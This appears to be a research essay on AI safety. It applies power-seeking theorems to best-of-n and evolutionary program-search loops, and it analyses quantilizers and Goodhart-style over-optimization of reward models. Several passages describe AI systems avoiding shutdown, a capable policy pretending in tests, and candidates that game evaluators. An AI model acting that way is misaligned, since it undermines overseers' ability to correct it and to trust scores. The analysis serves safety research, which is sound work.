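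The criterion can easily fail. In one of Turner's examples, a learner has a trillion actions, but only two of them lead to the first of three outcomes, and the rest are split evenly between the other two. If it tries 100 actions at random, it has about a 1 in 5 billion chance of finding the first outcome, so moving the highest reward to that outcome will almost never change what it learns.

The 2022 paper doesn't report an experiment of this kind, but one would be easy to run on a small selection loop. With four possible outcomes and four different scores, there are only 24 ways to assign the scores, so a researcher could run the loop many times under each and count which outcomes it selects most often. Turner worries that a capable policy might pretend not to be retargetable in such a test. Formulas and simple scripts have no goals and couldn't pretend, so the test should be more reliable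 for loops that select them.

Turner and Tadepalli's predictions about advanced AI are more speculative, as they acknowledge. They suggest that highly capable agents may pursue goals represented inside them, and that different reward functions would train different goals, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would change their priorities. If so, most reward functions would train advanced agents to seek power. They considered training safe as of 2022 because agents couldn't yet learn the long sequences of actions needed to stay on against their designers' wishes. They also conjecture that a procedure that approaches a power-seeking one in the limit will show the same tendency after a finite amount of training.

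Turner has doubted how these theorems frame the problem. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he called maximizing an objective an "unnatural or improper frame" for getting the properties people want from advanced AI. When he announced the 2022 paper, he wrote that the focus on optimal policies was a red herring for alignment, and that the earlier paper had strongly made the mistake of assuming that trained agents pursue their reward. He had delayed the announcement partly because he feared the result would reinforce misguided worries about utility maximization. But he still thought the theorems were informative about systems that choose by the consequences they care about, and that the 2022 paper might apply to realistic training.

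These doubts matter less for selection loops. Best-of-*n* keeps the candidate with the highest score, so the argument needs an assumption about what the candidates can bring about, but not that they care about their scores.

### Outcomes that matter

AlphaEvolve's search for a way to divide matrix multiplications into tiles is retargetable in a trivial sense. If the evaluator gave the highest score to a different tile size, the loop would look for a rule that chose that size. With ten sizes, a loop that always found the best one would avoid any given size under 90% of the possible score orderings. The same calculation explains why optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown. But choosing one tile size over another gives nobody more power. The theorem supports a conclusion about power only if the larger set of outcomes requires something like staying on or acquiring resources.

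The evaluator's parameters also have to allow the necessary swaps. If RankEvolve's users can change only its weights for recall and ranking quality, the orbit has just two members, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and the same weights swapped, and both reward finding relevant documents. To get an orbit in which most scoring rules favour keeping a server on, we would have to allow rules that give any score to any outcome, including many rules that no one would write.

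Retargeting over actions can also give the opposite result to retargeting over outcomes. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player can begin by going down a ladder, moving left or right, jumping, or pressing up, which does nothing. Suppose every first move except going down led to death. A procedure that assigned rewards to the first move alone would avoid the ladder under most reward functions, because there are four other moves, but one that assigned rewards to the final outcome would usually take it, because a living player can reach more outcomes.

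The same can happen in a program-search loop. Suppose the first line of a program can be any of four commands. Three shut the server down in different ways, so nothing after them runs. The fourth keeps it on, and the rest of the program can then produce any of nine results. If an evaluator scores only the first line, a shutdown command comes first in three quarters of the possible rankings of the four commands. If it scores the final result, shutdown is one of ten outcomes and comes first in only a tenth of their possible rankings.

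We therefore need to know what the evaluator scores before we can apply the theorem. An evaluator that rates texts by their style chooses among texts, regardless of what those texts would do if run. One that runs each program and scores the resulting state of the server chooses among outcomes, so the power-seeking version of the argument might apply. Turner and Tadepalli regard retargetability over actions as less worrying but also less useful in practice.

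The way a system randomizes matters for the same reason. Turner and Tadepalli contrast driving to a random destination, which usually requires staying on the road, with turning the steering wheel at random, which soon takes the car off it. A generator that makes random edits to code is closer to random steering, because many of the programs it produces will crash.

### When "most" goes in circles

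A reader of the 2022 paper found another difficulty, which is that the theorem's results can't always be chained together. The theorem gives conditions under which most parameters favour one outcome over another. But even if most scoring rules favour B over A, and most favour C over B, it doesn't follow that most favour C over A. The example below is equivalent to the reader's. A procedure has three settings that form one orbit, and it chooses among three outcomes with these probabilities:

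| Outcome | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 |
| B | 3/6 | 1/6 | 2/6 |
| C | 2/6 | 3/6 | 1/6 |

A is more likely than B under settings 2 and 3, B is more likely than C under settings 1 and 3, and C is more likely than A under settings 1 and 2. Each outcome therefore beats one other by two settings to one, forming a cycle. A loop that compares programs by how many of three tests they win can cycle in the same way.

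The paper proves only a limited form of transitivity, so the example doesn't contradict that result. The cycle also can't occur if the procedure always picks a single best option, because the options can then be ranked by the number of settings under which each one wins. But a loop that draws candidates at random returns each outcome only with some probability, so we can't assume that its tendencies won't form a cycle.

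The reader suggested comparing average probabilities instead of counting settings. In the example, each outcome has an average probability of 1/3, so the cycle becomes a three-way tie. This seems a better measure for selection loops because it accounts for how strongly each setting favours an outcome. However, it requires a stronger kind of retargetability: after a swap, the scores would have to favour the new outcome by at least as much as the original scores favoured the old one.

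### The evaluator people actually write

We can't learn which scoring rule people will write by counting the possible ones. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, makes this objection to results that assume little or nothing about an AI system's designers. He argues that such results show at most that designers should use some judgment. Choosing a good reward function may be difficult, but showing that it is requires a separate argument.

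He aims this objection mainly at the theorems about optimal agents, but it applies at least as well to selection loops. Suppose nine tenths of the possible scoring rules would select a script that keeps a server on when it should go off. If the engineers have an 80% chance of writing one of the other rules, the risk is 20%, not 90%. They can also run the loop, look at the winning scripts, and change the rule if the results are bad.

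Thorstad adds that assuming so little about designers may support only weak conclusions. He cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who found that under such minimal assumptions, agents with unknown goals would tend to preserve their options, keep their current goals and leave less to chance.

Turner answers that the count is still evidence about mistakes, because if there are many more ways to get an objective wrong than right, we should think it more likely that we have got it wrong. This is reasonable if designers know very little about how their scoring rule will work, but most mistakes in an evaluator are not random shuffles of the right one. For example, RankEvolve's score ignores running time, so a slow program can beat a faster one that finds slightly fewer relevant documents. We can't predict how often that will happen by counting permutations, because it depends on which programs the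 language model proposes and how many of the good ones are slow.

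## How much does the source of candidates matter?

If a player presses buttons at random in Pac-Man, a ghost usually catches Pac-Man early. If the player instead picked one of the game's possible endings at random and steered Pac-Man to it, Pac-Man would usually get past the early ghosts, because most endings come later.

Suppose Pac-Man has to pass ten junctions, and at each one a ghost waits down one of the two paths. If he turns at random, his chance of getting past all ten is 1/2¹⁰, or about 0.1%. Dying at each junction is a separate ending, so there are ten endings in which he dies. If another 90 endings lie beyond the last junction, an ending chosen at random has a 90% chance of requiring him to survive all ten.

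In their analysis of Montezuma's Revenge, Turner and Tadepalli consider a rule that picks a random screen the player could reach by step 1,000, and then a policy that leads there. The rule tends to leave the first room whatever the rewards are, because most of those screens are outside that room. But it only works if something can find a policy for any chosen screen, and random button presses can't. Most of the screens require the same few correct moves, which is why so many goals favour those moves and why random presses rarely reach those screens.

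An outer loop falls somewhere between choosing button presses at random and choosing endings at random, depending on the generator that supplies its candidates. If the generator produces random button presses, nearly every candidate dies at an early junction. The loop comes close to choosing among endings when the generator produces competent routes to many different endings.

### When the generator favours death

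Suppose a generator writes button sequences for the simplified Pac-Man game, of which 98% lead to death, 1% to the cherry and 1% to the apple. The loop draws *n* sequences and keeps the one whose outcome has the highest score.

If death has the lowest score, the loop returns it only when every draw leads to death, which has probability 0.98ⁿ. Survival becomes more likely than death when this falls below one half:

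*n* > ln 0.5 / ln 0.98 ≈ 34.3, so from *n* = 35.

If death scores higher than one fruit and lower than the other, drawing the worse fruit hardly helps, because any death in the sample beats it. Survival then depends on drawing the better fruit at least once. (The loop could also draw the worse fruit every time, but the chance of that is negligible.) The probability of never drawing the better fruit is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below one half when

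*n* > ln 0.5 / ln 0.99 ≈ 68.97, so from *n* = 69.

If death has the highest score, the loop returns it whenever at least one draw leads to it, so death is always more likely. Death ranks first in two of the six possible orders of scores, second in two, and third in two.

| Draws | Chance of death if it ranks last | If middle | If top | Orders that favour survival | Average chance of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
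| 1 | 98% | 98% | 98% | 0 of 6 | 98% |
| 10 | 81.7% | 90.4% | 100% | 0 of 6 | 90.7% |
| 35 | 49.3% | 70.3% | 100% | 2 of 6 | 73.2% |
| 69 | 24.8% | 49.98% | 100% | 4 of 6 | 58.3% |
| 100 | 13.3% | 36.6% | 100% | 4 of 6 | 49.96% |
| 500 | under 0.01% | 0.7% | 100% | 4 of 6 | 33.6% |

An optimal player survives under four of the six orders, but this loop matches that only with 69 or more draws. With fewer than 35 draws, the loop favours death under every order, and with 35 to 68 draws it still does under four of the six. The example is consistent with Turner and Tadepalli's theorem, because their best-of-*n* result requires a generator that samples uniformly.

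Counting the orders that favour survival also makes the loop look safer for Pac-Man than it is. At 69 draws, most orders favour survival, but two of them do so only barely, and the average chance of death is still 58%. On average, survival becomes more likely than death only at 100 draws.

### One large jump or several small ones

The same calculation works for any rare type of candidate. If a fraction *p* of the generator's outputs are of that type, the chance of at least one in *n* draws is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For small *p*, this chance reaches 50% at about 0.69/*p* draws and about 63% at 1/*p* draws. A type that makes up one in a million outputs therefore has a 50% chance of appearing within about 693,000 draws.

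Best-of-*n* can also raise the chance of getting a given type of candidate from *p* to at most *n* × *p*, whatever the evaluator rewards, because the winner is one of the *n* draws. With 60 draws, a one-in-a-million type wins at most 60 times in a million.

Evolutionary search can get around this limit. Suppose a program needs three specific changes, each of which appears independently in 1% of proposals. A generator that writes the whole program from scratch each time gets all three about once in a million attempts. A loop that keeps each change as soon as it appears needs about 100 attempts per change, or about 300 in total. But this works only if each change raises the score by itself. If the score rises only when all three are present, selection doesn't favor programs with just the first change, so inheritance helps little.

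Selecting once from 60 draws can make a particular outcome at most 60 times as likely as it would be without selection. If the 60 draws are split into six rounds of ten, each round can make a particular edit up to ten times as likely, so all six can make a particular series of edits up to a million times as likely. With the same number of draws, iterated selection can therefore move much further from its generator than one-shot selection, which stays close to it.

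An imperfect evaluator makes rare candidates hard to use even when draws are free. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure how well a language model covers the answers of some better policy. If that policy always gives one particular answer, and the model gives it with probability *p*, their coverage number is 1/*p*, and a higher number means worse coverage. They prove that in the worst case, any method of choosing among the model's answers falls short of the better policy by at least

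¼ × √(coverage × mean squared error of the evaluator).

Suppose true quality runs from 0 to 1 and an evaluator's mean squared error is 0.0001. The worst-case shortfall is then at least 0.025 when coverage is 100, and at least 0.25 when coverage is 10,000. The shortfall can be this large because the error is averaged over the model's usual answers. An evaluator could be wrong by a full point about an answer that appears once in 10,000 draws, and its mean squared error would rise by only 0.0001.

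### Staying close to the generator on purpose

Jessica Taylor's paper *Quantilizers* (2016) uses the limit on one-shot selection as a safety measure. A quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction *q* of a base distribution of actions, ranked by expected utility. Taylor's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), suggests in its summary *New paper* (2015) weighting the actions by how likely a human is to take them. An AI tasked with reducing cancer, for example, could score well by making people die of something else first. Humans would almost never do this, so a quantilizer would be unlikely to do it either. MIRI makes the same point about seizing control of resources.

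The guarantee follows from how the quantilizer picks. It discards all but a fraction *q* of the base distribution and scales up the rest, so no action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as before. Let *c*(*a*) be the harm that action *a* does and the utility function leaves out, and suppose it is never negative. Then

expected *c* under the quantilizer ≤ (1/*q*) × expected *c* under the base distribution.

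If ordinary human actions cause an average of $5 of unmeasured damage, a quantilizer that picks from the top 10% of those actions causes at most $50 on average, and one that picks from the top 1% causes at most $500. These limits hold whatever the damage consists of. A maximizer has no such guarantee, because it takes the action with the highest utility, and that action could be the source of all the damage.

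Best-of-*n* has a similar guarantee. The harm done by the winner can't exceed the total harm of all *n* draws, so its expected harm is at most *n* times that of a single draw. But a quantilizer gets more utility under the same limit. On average, the winner of a best-of-10 draw beats about 91% of the generator's outputs, while a random pick from the top 10% beats 95%. Taylor proved that no strategy with the same limit on expected harm gets more expected utility than a quantilizer.

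The guarantee weakens quickly if the agent acts more than once. If it makes six decisions, each drawn from the top 10%, and the harm comes from one particular combination, that combination can be up to a million times as likely as under the base distribution. MIRI lists repeated games among the situations where ordinary quantilizers behave poorly. Evolutionary search has the same weakness because it selects again in every round. An engineer who caps the number of draws per round but runs the loop for hundreds of rounds therefore gets almost no protection from the guarantee.

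The guarantee also depends on the utility function leaving out only harms. *when to use quantilization* considers what happens if it leaves out benefits as well. Suppose half of people's ordinary actions do $1 million of unforeseen good and the other half do $1 million of unforeseen harm. Someone who imitates people breaks even on average. But the actions with the highest measured utility might all come from the harmful half, and then a quantilizer would lose $1 million on average. If there is no limit on the size of these effects, only exact imitation has a guarantee. The post concludes that this is the more realistic assumption for a fully general, autonomous task, and leaves open whether quantilizers suit narrower tasks.

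### Language models as generators

Quantilizers need a base distribution that people trust, and nobody knows how to write one down. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests using a language model trained on human text. The user asks the model how a good person would carry out a task, samples several answers, and keeps the best. With a single sample, the result should be about as safe and capable as the person the model imitates.

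The post gives reasons for pessimism about going further. Sampling many times can produce the plan of a brilliant biologist on the best day of their life, or that of a deceptive AI pretending to be that biologist. Asking for an "extremely capable" person makes both more likely, even without extra draws. The gain is also small for the computing time it takes. Picking the best of 1,024 answers amounts to only ten bits of selection, equivalent to choosing the better half ten times in a row.

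A reader replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that optimize without a generative model, and need not improve on the generative model itself. The reader thought the more important danger was that the training data might not be safe. This seems right, since the guarantee is relative to the base distribution. If 5% of a model's answers are harmful, best-of-20 could return a harmful answer nearly two thirds of the time without exceeding its limit.

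Training on human text makes some outcomes much rarer than they would be if a loop chose endings uniformly. People who write maintenance scripts rarely sabotage their own servers, so a model that imitates them should rarely do so either. But the model also makes other outcomes far more common than random edits would. A 20-character command typed at random from 30 symbols has about one chance in 3.5 × 10²⁹ of being correct, while a language model may write it on the first attempt. The model is also far more likely than random edits to produce plans with many steps, such as starting a service, checking that it works and restarting it after a failure. A loop built on random mutation would have to find those steps one at a time, and each would have to raise the score.

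This is also why language models are useful for program search. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) credits them with proposing new kinds of moves and new starting arrangements, where a simpler search might only adjust numerical settings. Its system makes one model call per iteration and has no database of past programs. According to the paper's subtitle, the system broke ten records on Packomania, a site that lists the best known packings, for $28.

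A competent generator therefore brings a selection loop closer to choosing among endings. In Pac-Man, for example, the early ghosts are no obstacle if most of the generator's sequences avoid them. But the generator's outputs are still far from uniform, so we would have to sample them to predict what the loop will return.

### How much does evolution add?

In recent comparisons, evolutionary loops often do only slightly better than asking a model for many programs and keeping the best. The gap should be much larger if iterated search can reach candidates that independent sampling almost never produces.

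*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) analysed 600 runs of three evolutionary methods on five tasks. It compared each method's 8,000 proposals per task with 8,000 programs that the same model, GPT-5-mini, wrote from the task description alone. An evolutionary prompt also contains the current program and part of the archive, so a proposal used about six times as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) as a program written from the description alone. The paper therefore also compared the methods at equal numbers of tokens, after removing programs that exploited flaws in the scoring.

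| Task | Evolution's lead at equal proposals | Lead at equal tokens | Gain from the last doubling of independent samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangle problem | 31% to 33% | 23% to 28% | 1.37% |
| Cloudcast (data broadcasting) | 2% to 6% | −1% to 5% | 3.63% |
| Circle packing | 2% to 4% | 1% to 4% | 0.00% |
| Transaction scheduling | 3% to 4% | 2% to 4% | 0.44% |
| PRISM (model serving) | under 1% | under 1% | 0.38% |

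Evolution did much better only on the Heilbronn problem, which asks for points in a triangle placed so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Oved and colleagues explain that on this problem, editing a good program keeps improving it for a long time. This matches the condition for building rare candidates in steps, which is that each change must raise the score. On the other four tasks, a program written from scratch was almost as good and took far fewer resources to produce.

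These margins probably understate what evolution can do. The comparison stopped when the independent samples ran out, and by then evolution had used only about a fifth of its logged runs and was still improving. The scores also don't measure how unusual the winning programs were, and a program that scores 4% higher may work in a completely different way. A second model, Claude Haiku 4.5, produced the same pattern on the two mathematical tasks, but tests with a third model showed that the size of the lead depends on the model. The main results come from a small model, and a stronger one might write better programs from the start or make better use of its earlier attempts.

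The earlier study of programs that manage mobile networks found a clearer benefit from evolution, but it gave each method 64 proposals, so evolution may have had more computing time. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) also found that simple methods kept up with sophisticated evolutionary ones in several domains. According to that paper, an apparent gain from evolution can come from something else, such as expert knowledge that only one method received.

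More rounds don't always help either. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) ran each evolutionary method from 40 starts for 200 iterations. On all three systems tasks, every method reached its highest expected score before the last iteration. One peaked at the 40th iteration on transaction scheduling, and another at the 60th on PRISM. With a tenth of the full budget, the best plan on PRISM was 4 starts of 196 iterations for one method and 36 starts of 22 iterations for another. On Cloudcast, the method that ranked last with one start ranked first with 40. How good a candidate a loop finds therefore depends on how it divides its draws between starts and iterations, as well as on how many draws it makes.

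Designers can still learn something by sampling the generator before they run a loop. If 8,000 independent samples contain no program of some dangerous type, the base rate of that type is probably below about 0.04%, and best-of-100 would return such a program less than 4% of the time. The same test is much less informative for an evolutionary loop, because a few rounds of selection could make that type common if every step towards it raised the score.

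## How does selection over-optimize an evaluator that no candidate tries to fool?

A kind of candidate that appears once in a thousand draws can dominate a selection loop's output if the evaluator overrates it. This is a case of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when someone relies on them for control. The law is now usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In a selection loop, the measure is the evaluator's score. Over-optimization means selecting so hard on that score that the true value of the selected candidates levels off or falls.

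### Four mechanisms

In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided Goodhart's law into four mechanisms. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates one of them, regressional Goodhart, with a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. Height correlates imperfectly with skill, so the tallest players won't all be good.

In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes candidates outside the range where the score tracked the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes how this can happen to a reward model, a neural network that learns from people's comparisons to predict which answers they would prefer. If longer answers were better throughout its training data, the model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers well after extra length stops helping.

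Causal Goodhart occurs when the score and the goal are correlated but raising the score doesn't advance the goal. For example, informative answers tend to be long, but adding words doesn't add information. This does less harm in best-of-*n*, which picks from answers the generator already writes, so a long answer is still more likely than a short one to be informative. A program-search loop edits its candidates, and an edit that only adds padding can raise the score without making the answer more informative.

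*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes adversarial Goodhart as involving adversaries who try to game the proxy. It is the only one of the four variants that needs an agent with intentions, but selection can produce the same kind of output without one. Suppose a language model grades answers and gives top marks to any answer that claims experts have checked it. A generator trained on human text will occasionally write such a claim, because people do. With enough samples, the selection loop will find one and keep it, and the text may be identical to what a deceptive agent would have written. However, an agent that knew about the weakness could write the claim every time, while the loop depends on the generator producing it by chance.

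### When half the score is luck

Suppose each candidate has a true value *X* and the evaluator gives it a score of *X* + *Z*, where *Z* is the evaluator's error. If *X* and *Z* are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, the score has variance 2 and standard deviation √2, or about 1.414.

The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution is 2.508 on average, so the best-scoring of 100 candidates has an expected score of 2.508 × 1.414, or about 3.55. *X* and *Z* have the same distribution and contribute to the score in the same way, so on average each accounts for half of the winner's score. The winner's expected true value is therefore about 1.77, and the other 1.77 is error.

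If the variances differ, the expected true value of a candidate with score *s* is

*s* × Var(*X*) / (Var(*X*) + Var(*Z*)).

With an error variance of 3, for example, the best of 100 has an expected score of 5.02 but an expected true value of 1.25. The noisier evaluator gives its winner a higher score and picks a worse candidate. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

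More draws still help, because the winner's expected true value is half its expected score, and both keep growing with *n*. The expected true value reaches 2.29 at *n* = 1,000. Regressional Goodhart of this kind makes winners worse than their scores suggest, but it never makes extra selection harmful. Gao and colleagues conclude that if true value falls as the score rises, either the errors have a different distribution or another mechanism is involved.

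### One exploit in a thousand

Now suppose one candidate in a thousand is an exploit, which scores 10 and has a true value of 0. An ordinary candidate almost never scores that high, so an exploit wins whenever the loop draws one. The loop draws no exploits with probability 0.999ⁿ, and the winner is then the best of *n* ordinary candidates. The expected true value is therefore 0.999ⁿ times what it would be without exploits. At *n* = 100, that is 0.905 × 1.77, or about 1.60.

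| Draws | True value without exploits | Chance that an exploit wins | Expected score with exploits | Expected true value with exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.0% | 2.25 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 9.5% | 4.16 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 63.2% | 8.01 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | over 99.9% | 10.00 | under 0.01 |

True value peaks at about 1.61 with roughly 135 draws and then falls, while the score keeps rising. Someone who tested the loop at *n* = 10 would hardly notice the problem, because true value would be almost the same as without exploits and an exploit would win only one run in a hundred.

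If the generator in this example knew about the exploit and deliberately produced it in a tenth of its outputs, the expected true value at *n* = 10 would be 0.38 instead of 1.08. Over-optimization starts earlier when an agent tries to fool the evaluator, but it also happens without such an agent.

In this example the winners end up no better than a random candidate, because ordinary candidates are also worth 0 on average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call this a weak Goodhart's law, in which over-optimizing is useless, and distinguish it from a strong one, in which over-optimizing does harm. If each exploit were worth −5, the expected true value at *n* = 1,000 would be about −2.3, and picking a candidate at random would be better. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the version that applies depends on how often the measure and the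 goal differ by a very large amount.

### How far does the winner drift?

Designers often try to prevent over-optimization by keeping the output close to what the generator would normally produce. They usually measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the logarithm of how many times more likely selection has made an output, averaged over the outputs that selection returns.

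For best-of-*n*, suppose no two outputs have the same score. Let *u* be the share of the generator's outputs that score no higher than a given one. For a single draw, *u* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the winner of *n* draws it has density *n* *u*^(*n*−1), so the divergence is the winner's average value of

log *n* + (*n* − 1) log *u*.

The winner's average log *u* is −1/*n*, which gives log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. With natural logarithms, this is 1.40 at *n* = 10, 3.62 at *n* = 100 and 5.91 at *n* = 1,000.

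This formula is only an upper bound, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, although researchers had long quoted it as exact. If a generator has two equally likely outputs, selection can at most make the better one certain. That doubles its probability, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as *n* increases. The formula is accurate when every output is so rare that *n* draws almost never include the same one twice.

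A small divergence limits how much selection can gain. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves that if true values are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a divergence of *K* can't raise the expected true value by more than σ√(2*K*). At *n* = 100 and σ = 1, this limit is 2.69, and a loop with a perfect evaluator would gain 2.51. But the divergence doesn't determine how much of that gain a loop with an imperfect evaluator will get.

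### Heavy-tailed error

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a selection loop may produce no gain in the quality its evaluator is meant to measure if the evaluator's errors are heavy-tailed. Heavy-tailed means that extreme errors are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution.

Suppose a candidate needs a score of 10. If value and error are both standard normal, the chance that both are at least 5 is about ten billion times the chance that the error alone is at least 10, so a candidate with that score is almost certainly very good as well as lucky. Now suppose value is still normal, but the chance of an error above *x* is 1/*x*² for large *x*. The chance that the error alone is at least 10 is now 1%, while the chance that value and error are both at least 5 is about one in 90 million. Nearly every candidate that scores 10 has ordinary value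 and a huge error.

Kwa and colleagues prove that as the required score rises, the expected true value of the candidates that meet it falls back to the generator's average. The proof assumes that value and error are independent and that very high values are sufficiently rarer than very large errors. If the errors have thin enough tails and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value keeps growing instead.

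With the same heavy-tailed errors, limiting the divergence doesn't solve the problem. A system could behave exactly like the generator except once in 100,000 outputs, when it produces something that scores over a million. Its average score would be at least 10 points higher and its divergence about 0.00015, but its average true value would barely change. If errors were normally distributed, the generator would produce a score of a million so rarely that the same system's divergence would be in the millions.

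Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, work out more cases for best-of-*n*, assuming that true value has an upper limit. With normal errors, more draws always help, and the winner's true value approaches that limit. With Laplace errors, whose tails are somewhat heavier, the winner's value levels off below the limit. With heavy-tailed errors, it returns to the average.

Even normally distributed errors can lead selection to favor bad candidates if those candidates' scores vary more. Suppose half the candidates have a value of 1 and errors with a standard deviation of 1, and the other half have a value of −1 and errors with a standard deviation of 2. To score above 6, a good candidate needs an error of five standard deviations and a bad one needs only three and a half, so a bad candidate is about 800 times more likely to score that high. A loop that picks the top scorer from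 enough candidates will nearly always pick a bad one, even though good candidates score higher on average.

Real reward models may not have such heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores that two of them, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, gave to random text and to a language model's answers. Most of the distributions looked light-tailed and one was ambiguous. They also searched for text that the larger model would overrate. Producing the best such text 1% of the time would have required more than 13 units of divergence and raised the average score by less than 0.03. These results are reassuring about those two models, but the researchers measured scores rather than errors, and they doubt that errors are independent of true value in practice.

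### Experiments with a stand-in for people

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of over-optimization in reward models. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the source of true value. They trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of this "gold" model's comparisons between pairs of answers. Best-of-*n* then selected answers using a proxy, and the gold model scored the selected answers.

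The gold score first rose and then fell. If *d* is the square root of the divergence, it fitted the curve

gold score = *d*(α − β*d*),

where α and β depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data up to *n* = 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to *n* = 60,000. The curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β). With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is 1.25, at about 1,400 draws, and the score is still 1.16 at 60,000 draws. Because divergence grows with the logarithm of *n*, the fall can be very slow.

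Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they held up better under selection. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than chance. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mostly to extremal Goodhart and did not expect their models to be capable of adversarial strategies. Nothing in the experiment was trying to fool the proxy, so the result is good evidence that selection alone can cause over-optimization. It is weaker evidence about proxies for human judgment, because a gold model may share blind spots with proxies of the same design.

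Aouad and colleagues repeated the experiment with newer models to measure how much additional data helps. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion, and *n* went up to 8,192. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score each one reached. This peak grew roughly with √(log *M*), where *M* is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √(log *M*) fitted with an *R*² of 0.992, but log *M* fitted almost as well (0.990). The difference was clearer for the two larger proxies, where √(log *M*) again fitted better.

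They explain that comparisons only provide information about the quality of the answers that appear in them. Selecting harder than the data support just means choosing among answers whose quality the proxy can't measure. Under this model, adding comparisons helps slowly. If the gain is exactly proportional to √(log *M*), doubling the gain requires raising *M* to the fourth power, from 600 comparisons to about 130 billion.

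### Does it happen on tasks with right answers?

Later studies replaced the gold model with questions that have a correct answer. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, answer school mathematics problems (GSM8K), harder mathematics problems (MATH-500) and a varied set of reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard). The OASST reward model picked the best of up to 512 answers. On GSM8K, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 answers. On BIG-Bench Hard, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

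Gui and colleagues found such declines much less often. They generated 256 answers per problem on GSM8K and MATH-500 with a larger model and scored them with four reward models. When the reward models were given both the question and the answer, none of the eight combinations of reward model and benchmark showed a statistically clear decline. Accuracy did clearly decline when one reward model was given only the answers to MATH-500. It peaked at *n* = 4 and had dropped by 6 percentage points at *n* = 256. They also analysed public collections of answers in several domains, where failures were rare and all in code generation.

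The two results are compatible because the studies used different reward models and generators. They suggest that over-optimization is common with some evaluators and absent with others, at least up to a few hundred draws. Gui and colleagues warn against extrapolating further. A flaw that affects only the top-scoring 0.1% of outputs has little effect until *n* approaches 1,000.

### Remedies

Stopping at the right *n* takes no extra work when the loop runs, but someone has to find that *n* first. Khalaf and colleagues propose HedgeTune, an algorithm that finds it using examples with both proxy and true scores. It can also tune a softer version of best-of-*n*, in which a higher score makes a candidate more likely to win but doesn't guarantee it. Gui and colleagues use half of their labelled answers to check whether the top scorers are worse than average and to choose a limit on *n*, then test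 that limit on the other half. Their check was about as good at predicting where a limit would help as a standard measure of the reward model's ranking accuracy.

Both methods need labels, and a small labelled sample can easily miss a rare exploit. If one candidate in a thousand is an exploit, a sample of 100 labelled candidates will contain no exploits about 90% of the time.

Gui and colleagues prove that under best-of-*n*, true value changes direction no more often as *n* grows than it does as score rises. Khalaf and colleagues state that it changes direction at most once as *n* grows, which would make the best *n* easy to find, but this seems too strong. Suppose the only good candidates are those between the 70th and 80th percentiles of score and those in the top 0.01%. The highest-scoring of *n* candidates is then good 10% of the time at *n* = 1, 17% at *n* = 3, 1% at *n* = 20 and almost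 always at *n* = 100,000. A designer who stops raising *n* when true value first falls may therefore miss a later improvement, although stopping too early usually does less harm than continuing too far.

Another option is to limit the score. Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic case in reinforcement learning. In best-of-*n*, a limit helps only if it creates ties, because the same candidate still wins if the scores keep their order. In the example with one exploit per thousand, suppose the loop counts every score above 3 as 3 and breaks ties at random. At *n* = 1,000, there are typically about 17 ordinary candidates for each exploit at the top, so an exploit wins less than 6% of the time. The expected true value is 1.66, compared with 0.84 without the cap, and it stays there however large *n* gets. This works for the same reason as a quantilizer, which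 also picks at random from the top of a distribution. The drawback is that the cap also limits selection among ordinary candidates, which would have reached 2.29 without the cap or exploits.

Pessimistic selection lowers the scores of candidates the evaluator is likely to misjudge. Yu and colleagues trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers. Its predictions are poor on unusual answers, so they subtracted its prediction error from the reward model's score. The table gives the highest accuracy at any *n*, then the accuracy at *n* = 512.

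| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
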